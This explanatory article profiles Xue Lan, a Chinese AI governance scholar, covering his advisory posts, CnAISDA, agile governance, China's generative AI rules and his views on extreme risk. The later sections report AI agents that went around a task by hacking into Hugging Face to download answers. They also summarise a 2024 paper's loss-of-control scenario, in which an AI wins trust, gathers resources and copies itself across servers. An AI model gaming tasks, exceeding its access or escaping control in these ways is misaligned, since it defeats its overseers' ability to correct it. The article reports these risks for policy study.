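# Xue Lan on Chinese AI governance and international cooperation on extreme risks

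## Xue Lan's career and the institutions he speaks from

Xue Lan (薛澜, born 1959) is a Chinese scholar of public policy who studies how governments should manage artificial intelligence. He is dean of Schwarzman College, a graduate college at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and chairs the national expert committee that advises China's Ministry of Science and Technology on AI governance. He helped draft China's first AI principles in 2019, co-wrote a 2024 paper in the journal *Science* on the extreme risks of AI, and argues that China and the United States should cooperate on AI safety. He has no power to make law in any of his posts, though several give him access to the people who do.

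### From science policy to AI

Xue came to AI from public administration. According to *薛瀾*, his entry in the Chinese online encyclopedia Baidu Baike, he began a master's degree in technology management and public administration at the State University of New York at Stony Brook in 1985. He completed a doctorate in engineering and public policy at Carnegie Mellon University in 1991, taught at George Washington University, and returned to China in 1996 to join Tsinghua. His official Schwarzman College biography, *Lan Xue*, lists his fields as science and innovation policy, crisis management and global governance. His books include a history of Chinese science and technology policy from 1978 to 2018 and a co-translation of a work on trade-offs between environmental health risks.

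Xue was dean of Tsinghua's School of Public Policy and Management from 2008 to 2018, according to the Singapore Conference on AI's *Lan XUE* (2025). Biographies often credit him with leading the school from 2000 to 2018, but he spent the early part of that period in two deputy posts. In September 2018 he moved to Schwarzman College. About 80 percent of its master's students come from outside China, according to Singer, Elmgren and Guest's *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (2025), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank.

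His first AI post was on the 27-member Strategic Advisory Committee, which the science ministry set up in November 2017 to advise on carrying out China's national AI development plan. The State Council, China's cabinet, had published the plan that year. Seventeen members belonged to China's national academies of science or engineering, and five came from companies. Xue was one of two listed simply as professors. The full committee seems to have met only rarely. In *Profiles of Members of China's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Strategic Advisory Committee*, Murphy found Chinese press reports of only one full gathering after the founding meeting; it took place in February 2019.

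### The expert committee

A month later the same ministry created a smaller body, the National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Governance Expert Committee (the "expert committee"), and made Xue its chair. Xue described its task as researching policy recommendations and identifying areas for international cooperation, according to New America's *Translation* (2019), an annotated English version of the committee's first document. The seven original members were five academics and two company scientists, one from the online retailer JD.com and one from the facial recognition firm Megvii. The ministry presumably chose them, since it created the committee, but New America does not say how they were appointed.

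The committee writes documents and consults outsiders. The investor Kai-Fu Lee reportedly sent written suggestions to its first meeting. In June 2019 it issued the principles that Xue helped draft, and in 2021 it issued a set of ethical norms. Companies can ignore both without breaking a law. The committee can only recommend binding rules on AI, which come from government departments such as the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator.

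Xue thinks the soft approach has had some effect. In 2020 he told the journalist Dou Shicong that more AI companies had issued internal policies based on the principles, though he also wanted them to collect less user data and protect it better. *China's AI Principles Have Met With Initial Success, National Committee's Head Says* (Dou, 2020) names none of these companies, so the claim relies on the word of the committee's own chair. Xue still chaired the committee in July 2026, according to Fudan University's *Xue Lan* (2026).

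### A university institute, a cabinet post and a UN seat

Xue also heads Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG), which held the first of its annual international forums in 2020. I-AIIG lists government and corporate projects alongside its own research. Singer and colleagues credit it with recommendations on Chinese AI rules, studies of other countries' rules, and conferences where foreign and Chinese experts discuss the most advanced systems. It is a university institute with no regulatory powers, and it is not independent in the way an American university institute might be. Singer and colleagues point out that Chinese university presidents are generally Communist Party officials and that research priorities stay in line with national objectives.

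His post as counsellor to the State Council brings him closer to the centre of government. The Premier appoints the counsellors, whom Huanqiu, a Chinese news site, called the cabinet's "high advisers". They also meet the Premier occasionally. Xinhua's *Premier meets with counselors, researchers* (2021) records a symposium that Li Keqiang held with them as Premier in December 2021. Counsellors can advise ministers but have no vote and run no department. When Xue took up the post is unclear. He was not among the eleven new counsellors in gov.cn's *Premier issues certificates to new counselors and researchers* (2020), but he had the title by 2024, when the business magazine Caixin used it in *Xue Lan*, a speaker's biography for one of its forums.

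Xue has sat on the United Nations Committee of Experts on Public Administration since 2021, and his second term runs from 1 August 2025 to 31 July 2029. The Secretary-General nominates the committee's 24 members, and the Economic and Social Council, a body of member states, decides on the appointments. The United Nations' *Appointment of 24 members to the Committee of Experts on Public Administration* (2025) specifies that members serve in a personal capacity, so Xue does not formally represent China there. The Secretary-General must still weigh geographic balance, and the membership lists in UN DESA's *CEPA members (2002-present)* include at least one Chinese expert in every term. The committee studies how states run their administrations and makes recommendations to the Council. NYU's Center on International Cooperation calls it a technical advisory body in *Appointment of 24 experts to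 the Committee of Experts on Public Administration*. AI is at most one item in the committee's work, and the committee cannot bind any government.

### CnAISDA, China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is the newest of the bodies for which Xue speaks, and the one most directly concerned with catastrophic risk. It grew out of China's lack of an AI safety institute, a government body that tests frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time) for dangerous abilities such as helping a novice launch a cyberattack. Britain and the United States announced the first such institutes in November 2023, at a summit at Bletchley Park in England. China attended the summit and signed its declaration. A year later, when an international network of the institutes met in San Francisco, its ten initial members did not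 include China, although some Chinese experts joined sessions as individuals. DigiChina judged in *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) that the lack of an institute was at least part of the reason.

Xue was one of a small group working to fill the gap. Singer and colleagues list him with Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize; Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs; and Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who also sits on the expert committee. At a Beijing conference in June 2024, several Chinese speakers welcomed the idea of a national institute. The next month the Communist Party's leadership adopted the goal of an AI safety supervision and regulation system, but did not make clear which risks it meant. Rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai then set up institutions and websites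 that looked like bids for the role. In September Zeng showed a slide with the name "China AI Development and Safety Research Network" at the United Nations.

The best date for CnAISDA's founding is February 2025, though published dates conflict. On 6 February, DigiChina described CnAISDA's website and its entry in the Paris AI Action Summit's list of side events. Xue chaired its first public event, in Paris, on 11 February. This launch was also CnAISDA's first appearance abroad. I-AIIG, which helped to organise the event, also dates the official launch to February 2025 in *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026). *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from the American research institute MIRI, gives June 2025, which is too late. The error may come from a study the memo cites, which Singer and colleagues published that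 month. An earlier website with the same Chinese name existed by September 2024, but it named no people or organisations.

CnAISDA is a coalition of eight existing institutions:

- Tsinghua University and Peking University
- the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences
- the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, three research centres
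- the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology and the China Center for Information Industry Development, two research bodies linked to the industry ministry

CnAISDA's address and telephone number are at Tsinghua. At the launch its website named ten experts but no director. In mid-2025 Singer and colleagues could find no separate staff, research team or budget, whereas the British institute had started with £50 million a year and came to employ more than 100 people. They read the network form as a way for the government to avoid picking a winner among the rival institutions. Geopolitechs, in *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit*, was harsher, arguing that CnAISDA was not a concrete organisation and that its looseness suggested Beijing had not yet decided how to handle AI safety. The two readings are compatible, since a government that has not settled on a policy has good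 reason to keep all eight institutions involved.

CnAISDA mainly represents China. Xue introduced it in Paris as China's equivalent of an AI safety institute, there to speak for the Chinese side in talks with other countries' institutes. Some of its members test models, including for dangerous chemical knowledge, but at the time of the Carnegie study CnAISDA did no testing itself and had no authority over developers. Its later activity fits that description. On 18 July 2026 it held a closed-door evening meeting in Shanghai on how to evaluate frontier models and set standards for them. More than 70 people attended, including conference delegates from Britain, the United States and India, and Xue gave a talk on assessing national AI capabilities. I-AIIG also reports plans to advance research on evaluations and promote safety standards.

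CnAISDA has ties to the government, but they are loosely defined. According to I-AIIG's *"China AI Development and Safety Association" Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025), Chinese research institutions founded it with government support, and Fu Ying described it in similar words. Xue told the Paris audience that the association existed to implement the Global AI Governance Initiative, which the Chinese government issued in 2023. DigiChina saw no clear sign that CnAISDA was a government office, but noted that some members sit under ministries and that the state supervises them all. Singer and colleagues found the claim of official backing credible but could not establish which department gave it. They tentatively suggested the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency.

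The organization's Chinese and English names reflect the balance its founders had to strike. The Chinese name calls it a "network" for "development and safety", the order the Party uses for its own priorities, while the official English name puts safety first.

### Track II dialogue

Much of Xue's work abroad is Track II dialogue, in which non-officials from different countries hold talks meant to inform or prepare official ones. The participants can explore positions that their governments are not ready to take in public, then report back at home. Xue has signed joint statements of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, at which Chinese and Western scientists have met since 2023. In 2026 he and Zeng joined a discussion on Capitol Hill convened by US senator Bernie Sanders, a borderline case of Track II because Sanders is a sitting official. Pekingnology's *Xue Lan on AI Governance* (2026)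 places the discussion in May, but MIRI cites a recording dated 29 April.

An academic with official posts suits this kind of meeting. Unlike a diplomat, a professor can suggest an idea without the risk of committing a government to it. Xue can also take what he hears to the science ministry through the expert committee, or to the cabinet as a counsellor, which a professor without those posts could not easily do. Singer and colleagues write that academics in China often serve as main conduits for policy ideas. This role matters more when there are few official talks. In the summer of 2026, Pekingnology relayed reports that the Chinese and US governments were planning talks for mid-September, their first dedicated to AI safety since President Trump's return to office.

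This arrangement makes it hard for the foreigners he meets to tell whether Xue is giving his own opinion or trying out a position for a ministry, and he may not always need to separate the two. The setting helps a little, since in Paris he was introducing a body that claims to represent China, while he commits only himself when he signs a scientists' statement.

### How far his advice reaches policy

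The clearest record of Xue's access to power predates all his AI posts. On 17 January 2014, Premier Li Keqiang invited experts and entrepreneurs, including Xue, to Zhongnanhai, the leadership compound in Beijing, to comment on the draft of the government's annual work report. Xue urged stronger social regulation, better market conditions for innovation and a reform of pay in education and medicine, according to Tsinghua University's School of Public Policy and Management, in *Premier LI Keqiang Consulted with Dean XUE Lan on Government Work* (2014). The meeting was not about AI, and his attendance does not show that his advice changed the draft.

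The firmest evidence of Xue's influence on AI governance is the 2019 principles, which affected official language at a general level. A committee he chaired wrote them, and the ministry adopted them as its own achievement. Four months later, according to Huanqiu's *2019北京智源大会在京开幕* (2019), vice minister Li Meng listed the committee and its principles among the ministry's actions and presented them as a statement of China's basic attitude to responsible AI.

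Claims that CnAISDA influences China's top leadership rest on inference. Singer and colleagues suggest that the group may be shaping the thinking of Xi Jinping, the Party leader and president. They point to a study session on AI that the Politburo, the Party's top policy body, held in April 2025, two months after CnAISDA's launch in Paris. The official summary warned of unprecedented risks and called for systems of technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. Xi used nearly the same list in a July 2026 speech in Shanghai, which MIRI quotes. But the timing of the session doesn't show where the language came from. The leadership has many other advisers, and the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 model in January 2025 had also made AI a higher priority for economic reasons. Singer and colleagues think the government backed CnAISDA mainly to gain a place in international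 discussions, and they describe the group's concern with catastrophic risk as a minority position in Chinese AI policy.

They also call Xue an important external adviser to the State Council. His title as counsellor supports "adviser", but "important" is harder to establish without knowing what he has told the council about AI or what ministers did with his advice.

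## Agile governance and China's rules for AI

Xue is best known in AI policy for agile governance, his name for regulating quickly and provisionally, in cooperation with companies, and revising the rules as the technology changes. He gave a short account of it in April 2026, when Senator Sanders asked him what China was doing about the risks of AI. In the transcript, which appears in Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*, his answer has three parts:

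- Regulators should stop trying to be accurate and comprehensive all the time. They should act quickly, accept some holes in the rules and fill them later.
- Government and companies should stop playing "cat and mouse" and work together to find and deal with risks.
- Regulators should avoid heavy punishment where it may not work, except in cases of clear danger to the public interest.

Xue contrasts agile governance with how governments normally regulate. In Kuo's *Agile Governance* (2026), a podcast interview, he said that officials review all the evidence, draft rules without gaps, send them to experts and stakeholders, and complete due process. By the time they finish, AI has changed. He admitted that "agile" and "governance" make an odd pair, since governance suggests something formal and slow. He borrowed the speed from industry but still wants the rules to govern, so he doesn't regard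 the idea as deregulation.

Xue told Sanders that China's approach was also "adaptive", meaning that China built its rules in stages instead of attempting an overarching system "in a single stroke". In his account, it began with principles, moved on to basic laws and then wrote regulations for new technologies as they appeared. Agile governance describes how a regulator should make and enforce a rule, while adaptive governance describes how the whole body of rules grows. Xue does not strictly separate the two, because both include updating existing rules.

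### Origins in public administration

In *Agile Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China*, Hua traces the term "agile governance" to the World Economic Forum's white paper *Agile Governance*, from early 2018. Xue took up the term in a Chinese article in 2019, and in the same year his expert committee made agile governance the last of its eight AI principles.

Xue's co-authors Jia Kai and Zhao Jing developed the theory further with Fu Hongyu in *Dealing with Challenges of Uncertainty* (2023), which presents agile governance as a third way between industry self-regulation and conventional state regulation. They examined three cases: AI-generated fakes, the fairness of algorithms that assess the risk of crime, and responsibility for what recommendation algorithms show people. One difficulty they identified was "shared ignorance", where neither the regulator nor the company understands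 the risk. They proposed that the two learn together, submit to peer review and correct the rules through repeated feedback.

A year later, *Agile Governance Practices in Artificial Intelligence* (Xue, Jia and Zhao, 2024) addressed regulators' lack of guidance on how to achieve agility. The idea was widely endorsed by then, but bureaucracies cope badly with uncertainty. The paper proposed sorting AI applications by the features of their industry and the kinds of risk they pose, then choosing from a matching set of policy tools. Under this approach, a light touch need not be the default, since a regulator could treat a shopping assistant and a medical system quite differently.

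### Why ordinary lawmaking falls behind

In March 2024, Xue listed five challenges for AI governance at the China Development Forum, a state-run conference. The first was the pacing problem, in which technology changes faster than the laws and institutions meant to govern it. He later told Kuo that AI is a special case because new frontier models come out within months or even weeks of each other. He added that AI affects nearly all sectors, while biotechnology affects certain ones.

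The second challenge was ignorance on both sides. Xue said research had found that companies did not know what worried the government most, and the government did not know what risks the technology might bring. This is the main argument for ending the game of cat and mouse, because regulators need companies' knowledge to identify the risks, and companies that do not know the regulators' concerns may spend their safety budgets on the wrong problems.

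His third challenge was that misusing AI is cheap, while guarding against misuse is expensive. The summary in the China Development Research Foundation's *人工智能发展与治理专题研讨会* (2024) attributes a stronger claim to him, that prevention costs far more than the harm AI might cause. Taken literally, that would be a reason not to bother with prevention, which is hard to reconcile with the rest of his work. He more likely meant that defenders must spend far more than attackers. The two remaining challenges, overlapping international bodies and geopolitical rivalry, concern relations between states.

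Agile governance was one of his five remedies. The others were more safety research, self-regulation by companies, stronger global governance, and cooperation between China and the United States.

### The layers of China's rules

The 2019 principles are the most general layer. They call for harmony and friendliness to humans, fairness, inclusion, respect for privacy, safety and controllability, shared responsibility, open collaboration, and agile governance. The Ethical Norms of 2021 turned these aims into six basic requirements and 18 more specific ones for managing, developing, supplying and using AI. They require, for example, that people be able to stop an AI system at any time.

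Xue defended the norms partly on commercial grounds. In an interview on the Schwarzman College website, he said that small problems, if ignored, can pile up until all of society turns against a technology and its development stalls. He compared innovation and governance to two wheels that drive AI forward together.

The next layer is binding law. Xue calls the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law "foundational" because they set the legal framework in which AI systems operate. The Cybersecurity Law took effect in 2017, two years before the principles, so China did not build its rules in quite the order Xue gave. All three laws predate ChatGPT and none deals mainly with AI, though a later revision of the Cybersecurity Law added provisions on AI.

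The most specific binding rules come from the Cyberspace Administration of China and other government departments, which can issue them faster than the legislature can pass a law. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance* lists rules for recommendation algorithms, "deep synthesis" (the technology behind deepfakes), generative AI, the labelling of AI-generated content, AI ethics and human-like AI services. At the Sanders event, Zeng Yi described the rules on human-like services, which ten ministries had recently issued together. These rules restrict emotionally close interactions with children.

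Xue also counts voluntary company commitments as part of the system. At the 2025 AI conference in Shanghai, he said, "we organized" a group of Chinese AI companies to sign updated commitments on safe practices. The commitments can cover practices that are not yet regulated, but companies face no legal penalty for breaking them.

### From ChatGPT to the generative AI measures

Xue's own example of adaptation is China's rules for large language models. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 set off a rush to build Chinese equivalents, as Asia Society's *China’s Emerging Approach to Regulating General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence* describes. On 11 April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration published draft measures. It took comments until 10 May, according to the law firm Zhong Lun's *要点解析* (2023).

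The regulator approved a text on 23 May, only 13 days after the deadline. That date comes from the official text of the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services (2023). Publication followed on 13 July, and the measures took effect on 15 August. The final version differed from the draft in several ways:

| | Draft of April 2023 | Final text of July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Measures | Interim Measures |
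| Issuing bodies | Cyberspace Administration | Cyberspace Administration and six other agencies |
| Scope | Developing or using generative AI products to serve the public in China | Serving the public in China; research and internal use exempt if the public has no access |
| Outputs named | Text, images, sound, video and code | Text, images, audio and video |
| Penalties | Included fines and termination of the service | No fines of their own; correction first, then suspension if a provider refuses or the breach is serious |

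The narrower scope mattered most to companies. Duan, Cai and Jin (2023), in *平衡与发展*, a commentary for the law firm Han Kun, concluded that it greatly reduced the burden on developers still building a model. It also reassured firms that wanted to use generative AI for their own office work. The change in penalties is limited because fines under other laws still apply. The accounting firm PwC (2023), in *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》正式落地*, nonetheless interpreted this change as a preference for guiding companies before punishing them. Kawashima (2025), in *中国生成AI規制における「規制と技術革新」の均衡点*, described the whole revision as a sharp turn from the draft's strong controls towards innovation.

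The government eased the burden on industry but kept political control over what chatbots may tell the public. Article 4 of the final text still requires generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values". It also forbids them to produce content that incites people to subvert the state, overthrow the socialist system or split the country.

In late August, less than five months after the first draft of the measures, eight companies and institutions, including Baidu, ByteDance and SenseTime, opened their models to the Chinese public. Asian Legal Business identified these models as the first to complete registration under the measures.

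The case fits Xue's idea well in its speed and lighter penalties, but less well in its revisions. The large changes were made before the measures took effect, in response to comments, as in an ordinary consultation, rather than after seeing the rules in use. Much of the later adaptation has come through separate rules, such as those on human-like services, and in April 2026 Xue was still calling the 2023 text "temporary measures". The Cyberspace Administration led the drafting, so the case illustrates his theory but doesn't show that he influenced the outcome.

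### The debate over a general AI law

Xue's argument against writing all the rules at once applies to a first attempt at regulation, and his remark to Sanders about a "single stroke" described how China began regulating AI. The argument is compatible with a general AI law passed after years of experience with narrower rules.

The government has wavered on the timing of an AI law. The State Council said in 2023 that it would work towards one, and a team at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences soon published a scholars' draft, discussed in DigiChina's *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China’s Artificial Intelligence Law*. By 2024 most Chinese legal scholars in the debate favoured a law but still disagreed about its aims and structure, according to the editors' introduction to Yang, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues' *人工智能法* (2024). But in April 2025 Zhou Guangquan, a vice chair of the legislature's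 Constitution and Law Committee and dean of Tsinghua's law school, saw no immediate need for a comprehensive law and was reluctant to copy the European Union's risk-based approach, according to MLex's *China's legislature weighs AI regulation, cites need for research, gradual approach* (2025).

Official plans became more ambitious in 2026. In its annual legislative plan in May, the State Council called for faster work on comprehensive legislation for the "healthy development" of AI. The legislature was more cautious in its plan, telling the bodies concerned to research and draft, with formal review to follow if circumstances allowed. On 31 July a spokesman for the National Development and Reform Commission promised to speed up the AI law, as TMTPost's *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程* (2026) reported. The commission repeated the promise in November.

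China still has no national AI law, Caixin reported on 4 November 2026. In a session that ended two days later, the legislature adopted laws on cross-border corruption, public-interest litigation and Antarctica, but none on AI, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Local governments have made their own AI rules, which Liaowang's *AI立法地方探路* (2026) presented as useful trials for future national regulation.

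The legal scholar Zhi Zhenfeng gave the fullest defence of regulating separate fields before passing a general AI law in Legal Daily's *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* (2026). He argued that a general law written too early, in an attempt to cover everything, could end up as a set of empty principles. He said rules for separate fields are more precise, and national lawmakers can learn from court cases and local experiments. Zhi still wants a unified law once legislators understand the technology and its uses well enough. He would also move some existing requirements, such as safety assessments and the registration of algorithms, from departmental rules into higher-ranking law to give them more authority.

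A general law could work with agile governance if it mainly set out who decides what and by which procedure. In the same interview, Dai Xin, a vice dean of Peking University's law school, proposed a similar arrangement, with a stable framework at the top and some room for trial and error below. A law that fixed detailed duties for today's models would bring back the pacing problem, because the legislature would have to amend it whenever the technology changed.

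### What AI can learn from the car

Xue widened the argument in a speech at Tsinghua that he published in July 2026. He argued that a new technology needs more than laws, because its effects depend on the society around it as much as on the technology itself. His main example was the car. For a decade or two after Karl Benz built his prototype, cars were toys and status symbols for the rich, and most people still travelled by horse-drawn carriage on roads built for carriages.

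Cars entered ordinary life between about 1910 and 1945. Ford cut the price of the Model T from $850 to $300. (Xue dates its launch to 1913, the year of Ford's moving assembly line, but it went on sale in 1908.) Governments built roads, and petrol stations followed. Families who could not pay at once needed loans, and drivers needed insurance. Driving licences, traffic lights and traffic laws let millions of people share the roads. After the Second World War the car reshaped society in turn, as American families moved to the suburbs and countries came to depend on imported oil.

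Xue compared today's language models to the engines of the early car era. In his view they still lack much of what must surround them, which includes computing centres and power supplies, but also rules on data ownership, liability, audits and certification. He gave two examples of technology that had run ahead of its setting. Reports had suggested years earlier that AI could read medical images more accurately than doctors, yet nobody had settled who should answer for a fatal mistake. In California, officials told him that self-driving trucks were ready for long motorway journeys but would not spread quickly, because the drivers' unions opposed them. (Pekingnology published the English version of the speech, which Xue revised.)

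Xue concluded that organisations gain little by adding AI to their existing routines. They have to redesign the work, dividing tasks between people and machines according to their strengths and leaving the final decision to people. He was speaking of organisations in general, but the point applies directly to government. An office that adds a chatbot to an old approval procedure may answer questions faster but still take just as long to decide.

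The comparison also suggests that security can support development. In Xue's account, rules on safety and liability help a technology spread, because hospitals and passengers will not rely on a system they cannot trust. China's generative AI measures instead give development and security equal weight, as if officials had to trade one against the other. Xue's argument works well for everyday uses, but it is weaker where safety requires a developer to delay or abandon a powerful model, since someone then has to give up a benefit.

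### Harms that cannot be repaired

Provisional rules suit harms that people can repair. If a rule on chatbots leaves a gap, regulators can close it after the first complaints and compensate the users who were harmed. Traffic law developed in much this way, though many people died, because each crash was local and the next rule could still prevent others. Some of the larger effects in Xue's example, such as suburbs and oil imports, were much harder to undo because whole cities and economies depended on them by the time they became political problems.

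Xue acknowledges that AI could cause irreversible harm. He co-wrote the 2024 *Science* paper on extreme risks with 24 others. Tsinghua University's *我院薛澜教授加入25位专家学者联名在Science杂志发表重磅文章《人工智能飞速进步背景下的极端风险管理》* (2024) presents the paper in Chinese translation. The risks it covers include loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Revising a rule afterwards would not help in that case.

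Xue's exception for clear danger to the public covers at most part of this problem. As he worded it, the exception concerns when to punish companies, and punishment comes too late to prevent an irreversible disaster unless fear of it changes a company's behaviour beforehand. The exception also requires the danger to be clear, but if companies and regulators share the same ignorance, the gravest dangers may not look clear to either of them in time.

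The speed of Xue's approach is an advantage even for irreversible risks, because a rough rule in force before a dangerous model appears protects people better than a careful one adopted afterwards. But his three-part definition does not require developers to prove a system safe before they run or release it.

At the China Development Forum in March 2026, the economist Christopher Pissarides warned that governing AI risks late can easily cause irreversible damage. He suggested that high-risk applications should pass stress tests and pilot trials in a controlled setting, or sandbox, before a regulator approves their release. Low-risk products could skip this process, because he also thought that rules that stifle innovation defeat their own purpose. In his July speech, Xue listed sandboxes among the institutions that AI needs, so he could adopt this proposal without abandoning his approach.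 Regulators could use the classification he developed with Jia and Zhao to decide which systems must go through the process.

On the same panel, Xue had moved some way towards prevention, calling for controls that, unlike a fine, act before or during a failure. According to the China Development Research Foundation's *人工智能治理* (2026), he spoke about AI agents, systems that carry out complex tasks on their own, and cited a study that found security problems in 36.8 percent of 3,984 add-on "skills" for the agent tool OpenClaw. He wanted governance to shift from the safety of content to the safety of behaviour, with constant monitoring and limits on what agents may access, so that people can check, interrupt and trace what an agent does.

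The 2023 measures leave a larger gap. They require providers to register some models before offering them to the public, which gives officials a chance to stop a release, but they don't cover research that never reaches the public. This exemption is reasonable for ordinary commercial risks, such as a chatbot misleading customers, because those risks depend on public access. It is much harder to justify for a system that could escape its developers' control or be stolen while still in the laboratory.

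### Working with the companies

The cooperation that Xue recommends can also weaken oversight. A regulator who depends on companies for information may come to see risks as they do, and may hesitate to punish a partner. Xue's institutions work closely with industry. The expert committee has included company scientists from the start, and I-AIIG wrote a draft report on global AI governance, *全球人工智能治理与中国方案*, with the technology company Alibaba. These ties make independent checks more important, though they do not show that a company changed his advice.

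Ling and Ma (2025), in *家长式防控、守夜人看护与伴侣型监管*, call this kind of relationship "partner-type" regulation and find it in Britain as well as China. By contrast, they describe the European Union's style as parental and the United States as a night-watchman state. Partnership therefore doesn't require a Chinese political system, though the balance of power between the partners may differ greatly between countries.

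In China, the state has more power than the companies it regulates. It can suspend a service, and in its campaign against internet platforms from late 2020 it quickly tightened financial, competition and data rules. Companies therefore cannot be sure how long a tolerant period will last, a risk quite different from that of lax oversight. Liu (2022), in *数字经济视域下包容审慎监管的法治逻辑*, made a similar criticism of "inclusive and prudent" regulation, an official Chinese approach that gives new industries time to develop and room to make mistakes. Liu supported the approach but warned that its flexibility creates uncertainty, and called for open decision-making and stronger supervision of regulators.

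*A point–line–plane analysis of China's agile approach to AI governance* identifies six main groups with competing interests in Chinese AI policy and concludes that whether the agile approach matures will depend on trust between them. That trust would be easier to justify if outsiders could see what companies disclose to regulators and why regulators choose not to act. Under Xue's definition, regulators and companies should find risks together, but the definition doesn't specify who should check their work.

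## Extreme risks, loss of control and red lines

### Xue's three kinds of risk

In a July 2026 interview with *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper (translated into English by Pekingnology), Xue divided the risks of AI into malicious use or misuse, loss of control, and systemic risk, by which he meant AI's effects on different parts of society. He was most worried about loss of control.

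He said that misuse and loss of control had already begun to emerge, while systemic effects were only starting to appear because society had not yet adopted AI on a truly large scale. Small cases of loss of control already exist. Zhang Jing (2026), in *当AI开始自己升级自己，人类如何握住方向盘？*, describes one at OpenAI. AI agents there worked out that downloading the answers to a task was quicker than solving it, and several of them together hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to get the answers. The agents had clearly gone beyond their task, though this was far from an irreversible loss of control.

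Xue also told the newspaper that advance preparation was essential. Society had decades or even a century to adapt to earlier technologies, he said, while a new one can now arrive "like a tsunami". Requiring preparation in advance is a stricter standard than agile governance sets.

### Self-improvement and the question of a pause

Xue's most specific fear is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI in repeated rounds without human engineers. Today, engineers decide what to change in a model, test the result and choose whether to train the next version, so they have a chance to notice a problem and stop in each round. They would lose those chances if a model did all of this alone. Xue said nobody could then know what level of capability it might reach, and that humanity had to avoid that stage.

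According to Zhang Jing, OpenAI stated in September 2026 that fully autonomous self-improvement had not yet happened and that developers should not pursue it unless they could do so safely. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote the same month that partial forms of self-improvement had begun to appear across the industry. The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026) covers a paper in which 35 Chinese researchers divided self-improving AI into five levels.

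Xue partly accepts the popular description of AI as a partner. When his interviewer remarked that humanity might still need to keep its partner under control, Xue called this a likely point of contention and said that, in his own view, people must keep ultimate control. Human control is also government policy. In his Shanghai speech of 17 July, which MIRI quotes, Xi Jinping called for measures to ensure that AI is "always under human control".

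Xue was more careful about a pause in AI development. He said a growing number of people in the industry were asking whether it was time for one. When the interviewer asked if a pause could work, he turned to the danger of self-improvement and neither supported nor rejected the idea. His colleague Zeng Yi has been more direct, arguing in China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) that it is better to slow down a little and lay a solid foundation for safety. Since Zeng could say this in the state press, censorship alone probably doesn't explain Xue's caution.

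Xue did not estimate the probability or date of a catastrophe in the July interview or in his answers to Senator Sanders, published in Tsinghua University's *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026). He told Sanders that people may be unable to see the risks ahead, and listed this uncertainty first among the reasons for weak international cooperation. MIRI names him as one of three Chinese experts who have expressed concern about the "deadly potential" of superhuman AI, but quotes him only on fragmented international agreements. The joint texts he has signed are better evidence of such concern because they mention human extinction.

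His history of the car also gives a reason to distrust forecasts based on technology alone, because the spread of an invention depends on many other things. The argument is weaker for AI self-improvement, since a company could automate its own research without waiting for hospitals, unions or insurers to accept the technology.

Chinese official language has moved closer to these concerns since mid-2025, when Singer and colleagues called them a minority position. In September 2026 TC260, China's main standards body for cybersecurity and AI, wrote that AI had shown a trend towards recursive self-improvement that might exceed human control. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that the Party's theory journal *Qiushi* published an essay two months later warning that an "intelligence explosion" could threaten human survival. The essay did not call for slowing down, and some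 readers may take it as the journal's own view.

### The 2024 paper in *Science*

The fullest account of extreme risk that Xue has co-authored is the 2024 *Science* paper "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress", which Tsinghua University reproduced in English and Chinese. Three Turing Award winners, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, led the group that wrote it, so it would be wrong to credit Xue with any particular part.

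The authors began with the speed of AI progress. Every year, investment in training the most advanced models was tripling, chips were becoming 1.4 times more cost-effective, and training algorithms were becoming 2.5 times more efficient. Together, these rates increased the effective computing power behind the largest models roughly tenfold a year. Technology companies had enough cash to expand the latest training runs by 100 to 1,000 times. The authors saw no fundamental reason for progress to stop at human level, and thought that AI better than people in many critical fields might arrive "within this decade or the next".

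Autonomy makes such systems harder to control. Developers train a system with a reward signal that usually fails to capture everything they want, so the system may learn to meet its goal literally without doing what they intended. Training data also never covers every situation, and a system may pursue unwanted goals in unfamiliar ones. To advance those goals, it could win people's trust, acquire resources, influence decision-makers and copy itself across servers around the world. It might not need to scheme, because companies, governments and armies may give it important roles to improve efficiency. The authors wrote that, in the worst case, humanity could become extinct.

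They estimated that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications concerned safety, so they asked large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on it. Some of this research would make systems safer, for example by keeping them honest when people cannot easily check their output, or by revealing how they reach decisions. The rest would help people detect danger and limit the damage, through better tests for dangerous abilities and defences against AI-enabled attacks. They did not know whether research could solve these problems in time.

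Their plan for government had several parts:

- National oversight bodies would have technical experts and the authority to act quickly. They would concentrate on the few most powerful systems and spare small models and low-risk academic research.
- Outside auditors would get full access to a frontier model, including its inner workings, from the start of its development.
- Developers would submit a "safety case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system keeps risks within acceptable limits. Makers of aircraft and medical devices already do this.
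- Strict rules would take effect automatically when AI reached certain levels of capability, and relax if progress slowed.

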